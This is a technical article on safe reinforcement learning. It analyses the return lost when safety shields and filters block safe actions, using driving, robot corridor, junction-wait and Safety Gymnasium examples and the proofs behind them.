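Different teams often build the perception, prediction and control parts of a vehicle, and each may add its own margin. Suppose their errors are independent and normal, with standard deviations of 1, 3 and 1 metres. If each team chooses a margin that its error has a 1% chance of exceeding, the margins add up to $2.33 \times (1+3+1) \approx 11.6$ metres. But independent errors partly cancel, and their combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{1^2+3^2+1^2} \approx 3.3$ metres, so 7.7 metres would be enough to keep the overall failure rate at 1%. With the larger margin, the system fails about once in 4,400 cases instead of once in 100. If the errors tended to occur together, for instance because fog affected every sensor, more of the extra margin would be necessary.

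Simplified vehicle shapes increase the required distance between vehicles even when the forecast is perfect. Weiss and Behl's racing cars are 5.2 metres long and 2 metres wide. Two of them can drive side by side with their centres just over 2 metres apart, but circles drawn around them overlap until the centres are 5.6 metres apart.

Serfling and colleagues calculate a single collision probability that accounts for errors in both a robot's estimate of its own position and its forecasts of pedestrians' movements. In highly cluttered simulations, their planner's success rate was nearly 28% higher than that of established alternatives, and it had the shortest travel times.

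They also cite several studies in which planners collided far less often than their stated limit allowed, a sign that the margins were too wide. But greater uncertainty doesn't always make a planner more cautious. Suppose a robot will hit a pedestrian if the pedestrian's centre is within a particular square metre, and the forecast has a standard deviation of 4 metres in each direction. The chance that the centre is in any given square metre is then below 1%, even at the most likely position. A planner that allows a 1% chance of collision at each moment could drive straight through that position. Serfling and colleagues call this probability dilution. A margin measured in standard deviations would instead widen as the uncertainty grew.

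### Planning for every possible movement

Set-based prediction calculates every position another vehicle could reach within physical limits and certain traffic rules. It assigns no probabilities to these positions, and the agent must avoid them all. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, 2020) used this approach for the highway system described earlier.

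The agent can change lane to the left, change lane to the right or continue straight ahead. For each choice, the safety layer generates possible trajectories up to 2.7 seconds long and adds an emergency stop to the end of each. It compares the space the car would occupy with every position the surrounding vehicles could reach. It permits the choice if it finds a trajectory that avoids all those positions and ends in a state from which the car can stay safe. The car never carries out the emergency stop, which is there only to show that a safe way out exists.

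The limits assumed for vehicle movement determine the margin. Krasowski and her co-authors set maximum braking at 11.5 metres per second squared. A fast car that brakes this hard for 2.7 seconds ends up 42 metres behind the position predicted by a constant-speed forecast. With a limit of 8 metres per second squared, the gap would be 29 metres. Krasowski and her co-authors warn that limits set too high make the method hard to use, while limits set too low exclude real behaviour and make it unsafe.

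The experiments used recorded traffic from German highways. In each scenario, the agent replaced one vehicle, and its task was to reach that vehicle's final position, usually within about 12 seconds. Two networks were trained, a recurrent one, which retains information from earlier time steps, and a simpler feedforward one.

| Use of the mask | Recurrent network | Feedforward network |
|---|---|---|
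| Never | 95.0% reached the goal, 1.3% collided | 97.1% reached the goal, 0.8% collided |
| In training and testing | 87.5% reached the goal, none collided | 75.4% reached the goal, none collided |
| In testing only | about 87% reached the goal, none collided | about 87% reached the goal, none collided |

Roughly 12 points of the feedforward network's 22-point drop came from what it learned during masked training, since the same network reached about 87% of its goals under the same mask after training without the mask. The remaining gap of 8 to 10 points combines the performance lost to safety itself with margin regret. Real drivers had reached all of these goals, although some followed other cars more closely than the system's safe distance allowed. The researchers found the masked agent more cautious than normal drivers, especially in dense traffic, where the predicted positions left it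 little room.

Krasowski's dissertation, *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), contrasts such hard guarantees with probabilistic ones and with penalties in the reward. In her illustration, the car with the hard guarantee slows down to let an obstacle pass and reaches its goal later than the others. She warns that without a tight definition of safety, standing still may be the only action a system can verify as safe at an urban intersection.

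However, a probabilistic margin can be more cautious than worst-case prediction. Cantelli's margin for five vehicles allows for a car being 67 metres ahead of its forecast after five seconds. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour would have to accelerate steadily to about 90 to get that far ahead. If it can gain at most 4 metres per second squared, it can get no more than 50 metres ahead, so applying this physical limit would remove 17 metres of margin without adding risk.

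### Limits on the risk of an action

A shield can also limit the probability of failure directly, as Bouton and colleagues' mask does, without first calculating a distance. Let $\rho(s,a)$ be that probability if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as safely as possible. In a dangerous state, the absolute limit $\rho(s,a) \le \delta$ may rule out every action.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare each action with the safest one available. Their shield permits $a$ if

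$$\kappa\,\rho(s,a) \le \min_{a'} \rho(s,a'),$$

where $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strictness. At 1, only the safest actions remain, and at 0 the shield blocks nothing. At 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest.

This rule always leaves at least one action, but it can be needlessly strict when there is little danger. If the safest action has a risk of 0.001%, a shield with $\kappa = 0.5$ removes an action with a risk of 0.003%, even though that action would easily meet a 1% limit. If the safest action has no risk, the shield removes every action that has any risk. In a crowded state where the lowest risk is 4%, the same setting permits actions with a risk of 8%.

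Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering $\kappa$ when the agent stops making progress and restoring it once progress resumes. This can free an agent trapped by false blocks. But being stuck is not evidence that the blocked actions were safe, so lowering $\kappa$ may only expose the agent to more risk.

They tested the shield in the arcade game Pac-Man, calculating risks only ten steps ahead, partly because errors in the learned model of the ghosts accumulate. During training in a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won from 4% to 84%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, though the shield raised its average score from −129 to 340. The ghosts could surround the agent in ways a ten-step forecast did not reveal in time. In a warehouse simulation, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate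 from 16% to 71%. These comparisons show that a shield can help an agent that would otherwise keep failing, but they do not measure margin regret.

The lava grid in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* illustrates how a risk limit becomes a distance. The shield allows only actions whose risk is within an absolute limit, or the least risky actions if none qualifies. On slippery tiles, the agent has a 10% chance of sliding in the direction the tile slopes. In a simplified version where the agent cannot steer away between slides, its risk of falling into the lava is 10% from one tile away, 1% from two and 0.1% from three. Tightening the limit from 1% to 0.1% therefore adds one tile of distance.

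In the experiment, agents with either limit earned high rewards early in training. They gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for falling into the lava. Steps carried no penalty, so a longer detour reduced their return only through discounting. If the only path to the goal had been two tiles from the lava, the stricter limit could have kept the agent from reaching it and earning the point.

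## The value lost when safe actions are removed

The loss from a false block depends on how valuable the removed action was and how often the agent needed it. The performance difference lemma combines these factors by expressing the gap between two policies' returns as a sum of losses from single decisions.

### Adding up the losses from single decisions

Let $V_{\text{safe}}(s)$ and $Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)$ be the value and action value under the best safe policy, and let $\pi_{\text{mask}}$ be the best policy the mask permits. Assume for now that the mask never permits a dangerous action. In some states, $\pi_{\text{mask}}$ has to take an action $a$ that the best safe policy would not have chosen. That decision loses

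$$V_{\text{safe}}(s) - Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a),$$

even if the agent follows the best safe policy afterwards. The loss cannot be negative, because no safe action in $s$ is worth more than $V_{\text{safe}}(s)$.

Margin regret is the average of these losses over the states the masked policy visits, divided by $1-\gamma$:

$$V_{\text{safe}}(s_0) - V_{\text{mask}}(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d,\; a \sim \pi_{\text{mask}}}\left[V_{\text{safe}}(s) - Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\right].$$

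Here $d(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t P(s_t = s)$ is the share of time the masked policy spends in $s$, with later visits discounted. *Dual Approximation Policy Optimization* (2024) states the lemma in this form. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) proves a version for fixed-length tasks and credits the idea to Howard (1960) and Kakade and Langford (2002).

The proof takes a few lines. Follow the masked policy through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on. By the definition of an action value, $Q_{\text{safe}}(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected value of $r_t + \gamma V_{\text{safe}}(s_{t+1})$. The discounted sum of the losses is therefore

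$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\left(V_{\text{safe}}(s_t) - r_t - \gamma V_{\text{safe}}(s_{t+1})\right)\right].$$

Almost all the value terms cancel. The first step contributes $-\gamma V_{\text{safe}}(s_1)$, the second contributes $+\gamma V_{\text{safe}}(s_1)$, and the same happens at every later step. This leaves $V_{\text{safe}}(s_0)$ minus the discounted rewards, which add up to $V_{\text{mask}}(s_0)$. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) uses the same cancellation but stops the sum after $m$ steps, which leaves one more value term whose weight $\gamma^{m+1}$ shrinks to zero as $m$ grows. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because the weights $\gamma^t$ add up to it, and dividing by it turns them into the probabilities $d(s)$.

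Small, frequent losses can add up to a large regret because the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ multiplies them. The factor is 20 when $\gamma = 0.95$ and 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. If the agent loses 0.1 per decision to the mask in states that make up a tenth of its discounted time, the margin regret is 0.2 for the smaller $\gamma$ and 1 for the larger.

If the mask does permit dangerous actions, some of these losses can be negative and hide the cost of false blocks elsewhere.

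### Blocks that cost nothing

A false block causes no loss of value if the mask leaves an equally good action in the same state. It also causes no loss in a state that the best safe policy never reaches, because the mask still allows every action that policy takes.

Removing a safe action can reduce the value of a policy even if the masked policy never reaches the state where the action was removed, because it may avoid that state on account of the block. Similarly, a driver who knows that the far end of a tunnel is closed will take a slower route from the junction before it, even though nothing is blocked at the junction.

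Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, describe a task in which an agent has to reach an exit while evading a faster robot that it can see only at close range. The shield removes any move that could lead to a collision, however unlikely the collision is. Returns were similar with and without the shield, partly because the agent could usually find another move that was just as good, or could scan the grid to locate the robot.

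The value lost depends as much on the reward as on the mask. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to reorder stock for a warehouse. Its masks, which were not designed for safety, tied orders to a rule of thumb that tops up stock and outstanding orders to a fixed level. One mask allowed orders within 10 units of the rule's suggestion, and the other allowed any order at least that large. Storing a unit cost 1 per period.

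| Cost of losing a sale | No mask | Within 10 units of the rule | At least the rule's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.27 | 3.56 | 3.79 |
| 4 | 8.31 | 7.93 | 8.11 |

With random delivery times, the masks raised average costs per period by 9% and 16% when a lost sale was cheap, because the rule was a poor guide there. They lowered costs by 5% and 2% when a lost sale was expensive and the rule was nearly optimal. A mask cannot improve the best achievable policy, so these reductions must come from easier learning. The unmasked agent had not found the best policy after a million training steps. For the same reason, the 9% and 16% are only estimates of how much the masks raise the best policy's costs.

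### A corridor that closes

Increasing a safety margin can leave return unchanged over a wide range and then suddenly cause a large loss. For example, a robot 1 metre wide can reach its goal in 5 steps through a safe corridor 3 metres wide, or in 12 steps by a detour. It earns a reward of 1 at the goal, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.95$.

If the robot drives down the middle, it has 1 metre free on each side. With a margin of 0.9 metres it needs a width of 2.8 metres, so it fits, and the value is $0.95^5 = 0.774$, the same as with no margin. With a margin of 1.1 metres it needs 3.2 metres, so the mask blocks the corridor. The value falls to $0.95^{12} = 0.540$, and the margin regret is 0.233, or 30% of the achievable return.

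A small change in the forecast is enough to close the corridor. If the robot's position errors follow a normal distribution and each wall requires 2.33 standard deviations of clearance, a standard deviation of 40 centimetres gives a margin of 0.93 metres. At 45 centimetres, the margin is 1.05 metres and the corridor closes. Improving a very poor forecast so that the margin shrinks from 2 metres to 1.1 gains nothing, because the corridor stays closed until the margin falls to 1 metre.

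The lemma shows where the 0.233 comes from. If the robot can turn round on the detour and each step back takes as long as a step forward, the best safe policy is to go back and use the corridor unless the rest of the detour is shorter.

| Steps already taken on the detour | Shortest safe way to the goal | Discounted loss from one more step on the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 steps, through the corridor | 0.075 |
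| 1 | 6 steps, back to the corridor | 0.068 |
| 2 | 7 steps, back to the corridor | 0.061 |
| 3 | 8 steps, back to the corridor | 0.028 |
| 4 or more | onwards along the detour | 0 |

The losses add up to 0.233, apart from rounding. Only the starting state contains a false block. Of the total, 0.158 arises in later states where the mask removes nothing, because each further step takes the robot away from a corridor it could safely have used. Checking for losses only where the mask intervened would therefore miss about two thirds of the total.

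### When the limit applies to an average

The jump occurs because the mask either permits the corridor or forbids it. Some safety requirements instead limit an average, such as the expected number of minor knocks per delivery. The agent can then mix policies, for example by choosing a route at random before each trip.

Suppose the average collision risk must be at most 1% per trip, and a cautious forecast puts the corridor's risk at 1.25% and the detour's at zero. A mask that applies the 1% limit to every trip rules out the corridor, which reduces the value by 0.233. Under the averaged limit, the robot can take the corridor on 80% of trips, for a value of $0.8 \times 0.774 + 0.2 \times 0.540 = 0.727$, a loss of 0.047.

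Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, give a minimal example in which the limit on expected cost is 0.5. The best policy takes each of two actions half the time and earns 0.5 at an expected cost of exactly 0.5. A conventional shield blocks one of the actions outright, so an agent using it can never find this policy.

For limits on average cost, there is a general bound on the return lost to a safety margin. Let $R(\pi)$ be a policy's expected return and $C(\pi)$ its expected cost, which must not exceed $b$. Let $\pi_b$ be the best policy within this limit, and let $\pi_0$ be a strictly safe policy, whose expected cost is below the limit by a slack of $\zeta$. An engineer who doesn't fully trust the cost estimates tightens the limit from $b$ to $b - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon \le \zeta$.

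Now let the agent follow $\pi_0$ with probability $\varepsilon/\zeta$ and $\pi_b$ otherwise. Its expected cost is at most

$$\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\zeta}\right) b + \frac{\varepsilon}{\zeta}\,(b - \zeta) = b - \varepsilon,$$

so the mixture meets the tightened limit. Its return is lower than that of $\pi_b$ by $(\varepsilon/\zeta)\,(R(\pi_b) - R(\pi_0))$. The best policy under the tightened limit does at least as well as this mixture, and therefore

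$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\zeta}\left(R(\pi_b) - R(\pi_0)\right).$$

With a limit of 0.12 knocks per delivery and a strictly safe policy that causes 0.02, the slack is 0.1. If the best policy within the limit earns 100 and the strictly safe one earns 60, tightening the limit by 0.02 lowers the best achievable return by at most $0.2 \times 40 = 8$, because following the strictly safe policy on one delivery in five and the best policy on the rest meets the tighter limit on average.

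The same result has a reading in terms of prices. In constrained optimisation, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the price, in units of return, of a small change in the limit. *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (2020) states the standard condition for this to work, known as Slater's condition: a strictly safe policy must exist. There is then a price $\lambda \ge 0$ such that every policy, mixed or not, satisfies

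$$R(\pi) - \lambda\,(C(\pi) - b) \le R(\pi_b).$$

With penalty $\lambda$ per unit of excess, no policy can gain by exceeding the limit. Putting $\pi_0$ into the inequality gives $\lambda \le (R(\pi_b) - R(\pi_0))/\zeta$, the bound that *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves. In the example, $\lambda$ is at most 400 per knock, and $400 \times 0.02$ is again 8.

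The inequality also gives a lower bound on the loss. Any policy that meets the tightened limit has $C(\pi) - b \le -\varepsilon$, so $R(\pi) \le R(\pi_b) - \lambda\varepsilon$. If $\lambda$ were 150 per knock, the loss from tightening the limit by 0.02 would be between 3 and 8.

More slack therefore reduces the loss from a given margin. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) finds the same proportion, a loss on the order of the tightening divided by the slack, for agents that learn from recorded data. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) starts instead from the loss the designer will accept and tightens the limit by that loss times the slack, divided by 32. For an acceptable loss of 0.05 and a slack of 0.1, the tightening is about 0.00016. The cost estimates must then be precise enough for this small margin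 to cover their errors, which takes a great deal of data.

An averaged limit suits harms that add up, such as wear or minor damage, but is harder to defend for injuries. When the robot takes the corridor, people there face the full estimated risk of 1.25%, and its detours on other days don't reduce that risk.

A shield can recover some of this flexibility by tracking risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pairs every state with a budget, the probability of failure that the agent may still incur from there. Every policy that stays within its budget is safe. If the shield is computed from the exact lowest achievable risk in each state, the best of these policies is also the best under the original limit, so its margin regret is zero. Heck and colleagues proved that no such shield can permit every safe policy, but zero regret requires only that it permit the best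 one, and the agent can still use its budget where the reward is highest.

Experiments by Heck and colleagues indicate how much this kind of memory can matter. In a simulated drone delivery where the probability of failure was limited to 20%, a shield that used only the current state allowed 24% of the choices made by a drone trained without regard to safety. A shield that also used the flight's history allowed 66%. Both shields kept the drone within the limit. These figures measure permitted choices, not return, so the difference in regret could be larger or smaller than they suggest.

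### Waiting for a longer gap

At a junction, a wider margin rarely rules out the turn for good. It makes the car wait for a longer gap, and in busy traffic long gaps are rare. Traffic engineers have a formula for this wait, which Adams derived in 1936 for pedestrians crossing a road. As Cowan (1984), in *Adams’ formula revised*, explains, it assumes that cars arrive at random and independently, at a rate of $q$ per second. The average wait for a gap of at least $\tau$ seconds is then

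$$D = \frac{e^{q\tau} - q\tau - 1}{q}.$$

$D$ is the average number of gaps the car rejects multiplied by their average length. A gap is long enough with probability $e^{-q\tau}$, so the car rejects an average of $e^{q\tau} - 1$ gaps before accepting one. The rejected gaps last $1/q - \tau/(e^{q\tau} - 1)$ seconds on average.

The earlier five-second turn needed a gap of about 6 seconds under the normal distribution and 10 seconds under Cantelli's inequality. The table shows the average waits for these two gaps in light traffic (a car every 10 seconds on average) and heavy traffic (a car every 3.3 seconds). The last column uses Cowan's revised formula.

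| Traffic | Required gap | Wait, Adams' formula | Wait, Cowan's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light ($q = 0.1$) | 6 s | 2.2 s | 4.6 s |
| Light ($q = 0.1$) | 10 s | 7.2 s | 11.8 s |
| Heavy ($q = 0.3$) | 6 s | 10.8 s | 38.5 s |
| Heavy ($q = 0.3$) | 10 s | 53.6 s | 151.4 s |

Suppose a 6-second gap is truly safe and the reward is minus one per second, without discounting. Adams' formula then gives a margin regret of 5 seconds in light traffic and 43 seconds in heavy traffic, even though the predictor and its errors are the same in both cases.

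Each extra second of margin also adds more waiting time than the last. The slope of $D$ with respect to $\tau$ is $e^{q\tau} - 1$, which is also the average number of rejected gaps. In heavy traffic, waiting time rises by about 5 seconds per second of added margin when the required gap is 6 seconds, and by 19 when it is 10 seconds. An engineer with a very wide margin therefore gains most from the first improvements to the forecast, unlike in the case of the robot at the corridor.

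Real cars keep about two seconds apart and travel in bunches rather than arriving independently, so Cowan expected Adams' formula to do badly in dense traffic. In his model, bunches of random size alternate with random gaps. The figures in the table assume two-second spacing and his relationship between bunch size and flow for roads where drivers have had plenty of chances to overtake. The waits are longer partly because his pedestrians wait two seconds after the last car in a bunch before judging the gap. In heavy traffic, the extra wait from the wider margin rises from 43 seconds to 113.

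Both formulas describe one road user waiting alone. *Average Delay at an Unsignalized Intersection with Two Major Streams* starts from this "Adams' delay" and adds the effect of a queue on the side road. If every departing car uses up the full gap it required, Adams' assumptions allow a departure every 17 seconds on average with a 6-second gap and every 64 seconds with a 10-second gap. If a car joins the queue every 30 seconds, the queue stays manageable with the 6-second gap but grows with the 10-second gap for as long as the heavy traffic lasts. Measuring only the learning car's own return leaves out the delay to everyone behind it.

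The car loses this time on every visit to the junction, so cumulative regret keeps growing for as long as the margin stays the same.

### What the best safe policy is allowed to know

All these calculations compare the masked agent with a best safe policy, and the result depends on how much information that policy has. *Safe Control with Minimal Regret* (2022) uses a common benchmark from control theory, a "clairvoyant" controller that is given all future disturbances and outperforms every other controller whatever those disturbances are. The clairvoyant controller can be made to obey the same safety limits, but it still has information that no real controller could have.

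Almost every safety margin looks wasteful when compared with a clairvoyant policy. For example, suppose a car is waiting to turn at a junction. In 2% of the situations that look identical to its sensors, the oncoming driver speeds up and would hit the car if it turned. The safety requirement allows a 1% risk per turn, so the masked car always waits, which adds 5 seconds. A clairvoyant car waits only in the dangerous 2% of cases and loses 0.1 seconds on average. The masked car's regret is therefore 4.9 seconds, even though no car with the same sensors and risk limit could have turned.

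At another junction the true risk is 0.4%, but a loose bound puts it at 2%, so the masked car also waits. The clairvoyant car loses 0.02 seconds on average there, so the regret is 4.98 seconds. The regret is almost the same at both junctions, although only the second has a faulty margin.

A comparator with the car's own information, the true probabilities and the same risk limit separates the two junctions. It waits at the first and turns at the second, which gives regrets of 0 and 5 seconds. Margin regret should use this comparator as the "best safe policy", because the regret then includes only the time lost to loose bounds. The risk limits must match because a comparator allowed a 3% risk would turn at both junctions, and the 5 seconds of regret at the first would measure the time lost to a stricter safety requirement.

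Margin regret does not, however, measure the value of better information. Suppose a new sensor could show whether the oncoming driver was accelerating. The car would then wait at the first junction only when the danger was real, and its average delay would fall from 5 seconds to 0.1. Margin regret at that junction was already zero without the sensor, so it does not reflect this possible gain. To value the sensor, an engineer has to compare the best safe policy with it to the best safe policy without it.

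*Regret-Optimal Control for Finite-State Systems* (2026) provides benchmarks between these extremes, using policies that have information about a fixed number of future steps. With steps of 0.2 seconds, a policy with information about the next 25 steps can determine whether a five-second turn will be safe, but not how long the next gap will take to arrive. Its advantage over the best safe policy is roughly the value of a perfect five-second forecast.

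### A rover that may run out of fuel

An experiment by Carr and colleagues shows how easily reward lost to safety itself can be mistaken for reward lost to an over-cautious shield. In their Refuel task, a rover must cross a six-by-six grid from one corner to the opposite one. It earns 10 points for arriving and nothing otherwise. An obstacle lies on the diagonal, every move uses energy, and a full battery holds 8 units. The rover can recharge at certain stations, but its readings of its position and battery level are noisy, and its moves do not always go as planned. A collision or an empty battery ends the episode.

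The shield keeps the rover in a winning region, which *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) defines as one from which an agent can stay safe and reach the goal with probability one. Just before the rover strays too far from a station, the shield makes it turn back and recharge. The rover may need several attempts before its moves turn out well enough to reach the goal.

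Carr and colleagues found that an unshielded rover could do better than a shielded one in very short episodes, which leave no time for several attempts. The unshielded rover risked running out of battery and reached the goal in under 13 steps in many cases, though not all, while the shielded rover never reached it. The difference faded in longer episodes because the shielded rover had more chances to reach the goal.

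The unshielded agent earned its extra return with policies that break the requirement never to run out of energy. To that extent, the gap is return that an agent must give up to meet the requirement. There would be margin regret only if the shield blocked a policy that could reach the goal in time without ever risking an empty battery.

This could happen in two ways. The shield may have used a winning region smaller than the largest possible one. It also enforces safety beyond the end of the episode, so it blocks a move that would leave the rover stranded on step 20 even if the episode ends on step 13. If the requirement covers only the episode, that is a false block. Carr and colleagues note that shields for a limited number of steps are possible, and such a shield would remove the second source of loss.

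The answer would also change if the rover's owners accepted a small risk. The shield checks only whether an outcome is possible, not how likely it is, so it treats a one-in-a-million chance of an empty battery the same as a 50% chance. Under a 1% limit, some of the actions it blocks would count as safe, and part of the same gap would become margin regret, even though neither agent's behaviour had changed.

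Dividing the gap requires knowing the highest return that any safe policy can achieve in 13 steps. Carr and colleagues plot only the returns of trained agents, with and without the shield. Because the task has only 270 states and so few steps, it may well be possible to calculate the missing figure exactly.

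## When a safety filter costs nothing in the long run

Oh and colleagues prove that a safety filter need not limit what an agent can finally achieve, even though it removes actions and interferes with learning. If the filter overrides only the actions after which the agent could no longer guarantee its safety, an agent trained with the filter can get arbitrarily close to the best safe policy. Several papers they cite expect the interference with learning to limit the agent's final performance.

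### An environment where every action is safe

Oh and colleagues start from a *safety-critical Markov decision process*, which is an ordinary decision process with a failure set $\mathcal{F}$. The agent must maximise its expected return subject to

$$\Pr(s_t \notin \mathcal{F} \text{ for all } t) = 1.$$

Unlike the averaged limits described earlier, this rules out even an occasional crash.

The agent can meet this requirement only from states in $\Omega^*$, the maximal safe set.

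A filter $\phi$ receives the state and the proposed action, and returns the action that the agent carries out. It is *perfect* if, in every state of $\Omega^*$,

$$\phi(s,a) \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) \text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \text{ for every } a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

The first condition guarantees safety, and the second rules out false blocks. Neither specifies which safe action should replace a dangerous one.

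The *filtered environment* includes the filter as part of the world. The agent proposes $a$, but the reward and the next state follow from $\phi(s,a)$. If the car at the junction proposes a dangerous turn and the filter makes it wait, the agent learns that proposing a turn in that state uses up a second and leaves the car where it was.

### The theorem and why it holds

The theorem assumes that training starts in $\Omega^*$, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. It makes three claims:

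- **Safe learning.** The agent never leaves $\Omega^*$ during training, whatever algorithm it uses.
- **Convergence.** An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes of this kind also converges in the filtered environment, as long as its usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold there.
- **Optimality.** If a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered environment, then running it through the same filter in the real environment gives a safe policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe one.

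The third claim depends on which actions can come out of the filter. No dangerous action can, by the first condition. Every safe action can, by the second, because the agent only has to propose it. Choosing freely among all proposals is therefore equivalent to choosing among the safe actions. For any estimate $V$ of the states' values,

$$\sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \left\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,\phi(s,a)] \right\} = \sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a] \right\}.$$

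Each side of the equation is a rule for improving the value estimate. Each application multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so repeated application converges to the optimal values of the filtered environment for the left side and to the values of the best safe policy for the right side. The two rules are identical, so these values are equal.

A policy also earns the same return in the filtered environment as when it runs through the filter in the real one, so a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ in training remains a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ in use.

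The learned policy may be dangerous without its filter. If the filter always replaces a dangerous turn with waiting, training gives the agent no incentive to stop proposing the turn.

### Why the agent has to train with the filter

Filtering a policy after training can produce poor results even if the filter is perfect. Suppose the car from the intersection study can wait or accelerate at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 metres per second squared, and that 1.5 is unsafe. Waiting is worth 7, accelerating at 0.5 is worth 3 and accelerating at 1.0 is worth 4. An agent trained without the filter prefers 1.5, so a filter that substitutes the closest safe action makes it accelerate at 1.0, even though waiting is worth more. An agent trained with the filter would learn that proposing 1.5 yields only 4, and would propose waiting.

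Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) identified this problem for agents that learn action values in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*. They solve it by choosing the safe action with the highest learned value, as an action mask does. They prove that this gives the best safe policy if the learned values are correct for all safe actions. Those values must be calculated on the assumption that the agent will also choose safely later.

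Other algorithms adjust the policy directly, following the gradient of the return. If the filter moves a proposed steering angle back to the edge of the safe range, proposing an even sharper angle doesn't change the angle applied. A gradient computed without accounting for the filter can still push the policy toward sharper angles. Gros and colleagues derive a correction that, when the boundary is flat, removes the part of the gradient pointing across it.

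The correction is simpler when the policy draws its actions at random. The algorithm should use the probability of the action the policy proposed, together with the return from the action the car took. A standard algorithm already does this if it treats the filter as part of the environment, so the result agrees with the later theorem.

There is a guarantee for filters added to a finished policy, but it is weak. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) bounds the lost return by

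$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\,A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\bar\delta},$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest amount by which any action's value differs from the policy's average in the same state, and $\bar\delta$ measures how far the filter shifts the policy's action probabilities (their Kullback–Leibler divergence). With $\gamma = 0.99$, $A_{\max} = 1$ and $\bar\delta = 0.01$, the bound is 1,400. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100, so the bound provides no information. It also compares the filtered policy with the original one, which may have earned its return by taking risks.

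### The experiments

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulations for safe reinforcement learning. In both, the agent drives a small car with two powered wheels inside a square wall. In Goal, it earns reward for approaching and reaching a fixed target and must avoid four pillars. In Circle, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle. Touching a pillar or crossing the wall counts as a violation.

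They used soft actor-critic, a common learning algorithm for continuous actions, and compared two filters. The rollout filter uses the simulation check described earlier, giving a learned fallback policy up to 100 steps to bring the car safely to a stop. The value filter instead uses a neural network's estimate of whether the car can stay safe, without running the simulation.

The two baselines were soft actor-critic without a filter, where a violation ended the episode, and constrained policy optimisation, which limits the average cost of violations. Oh and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps per run on Goal and 150,000 on Circle, and present the results as learning curves.

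| Method | Violations in training | Final return, Goal | Final return, Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout filter | None | Similar to value filter | Highest |
| Value filter | Some, but fewer than either baseline | Similar to rollout filter | Similar to unfiltered agent |
| Soft actor-critic, no filter | Second most on Goal, most on Circle | Similar to filtered agents | Similar to value filter |
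| Constrained policy optimisation | Most on Goal, second most on Circle | Much lower, but caught up with longer training | Very little, but similar to unfiltered agent after longer training |

The rollout filter prevented every violation, and its return was no lower than either baseline's. This is good evidence that filtering need not reduce return, but it doesn't show that margin regret was zero. On Circle, the agent with the rollout filter got a higher return than the unfiltered agent. A filter cannot improve the best achievable policy, so the unfiltered agent had not found its best one. A filtered agent could therefore match the unfiltered agent's return even if the filter blocked actions that a better policy would use.

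The tasks also made safety easy to predict. Only the car moves, so a stationary car is safe, and the rollout filter, which forecasts the car's path with a simulator, has no other drivers to misjudge. The value filter does make prediction errors, and its threshold acts as a margin against them. Oh and colleagues tried a range of thresholds for each task and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations. An engineer who could not risk crashes during testing would have to set the threshold without this information.

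### What remains when the filter is imperfect

A filter with a safety margin breaks the second condition because it changes some safe actions. Suppose it permits only a smaller set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{mask}}(s)$, leaves actions in that set unchanged, and always picks its replacements from the same set. The proof still works with $\mathcal{A}_{\text{mask}}$ in place of $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}$, but the agent now approaches the best policy the filter permits, so its long-run loss equals the margin regret.

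The theorem therefore implies that if the agent trains with the filter and learns successfully, any permanent loss comes entirely from safe actions that the filter blocks. Overriding the agent's proposals does not in itself cause a permanent loss.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, applied the theorem to a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, which had to walk while keeping clear of a protected region. They trained the walking policy through a learned filter, and it kept 97% of the unfiltered return with a safety rate of 99.95%. They note that their filter only approximates a perfect one, so the theorem does not guarantee the robot's safety or performance. The missing 3% may include both return lost to the safety requirement itself and margin regret, and the remaining violations may have made either loss look smaller than it was.

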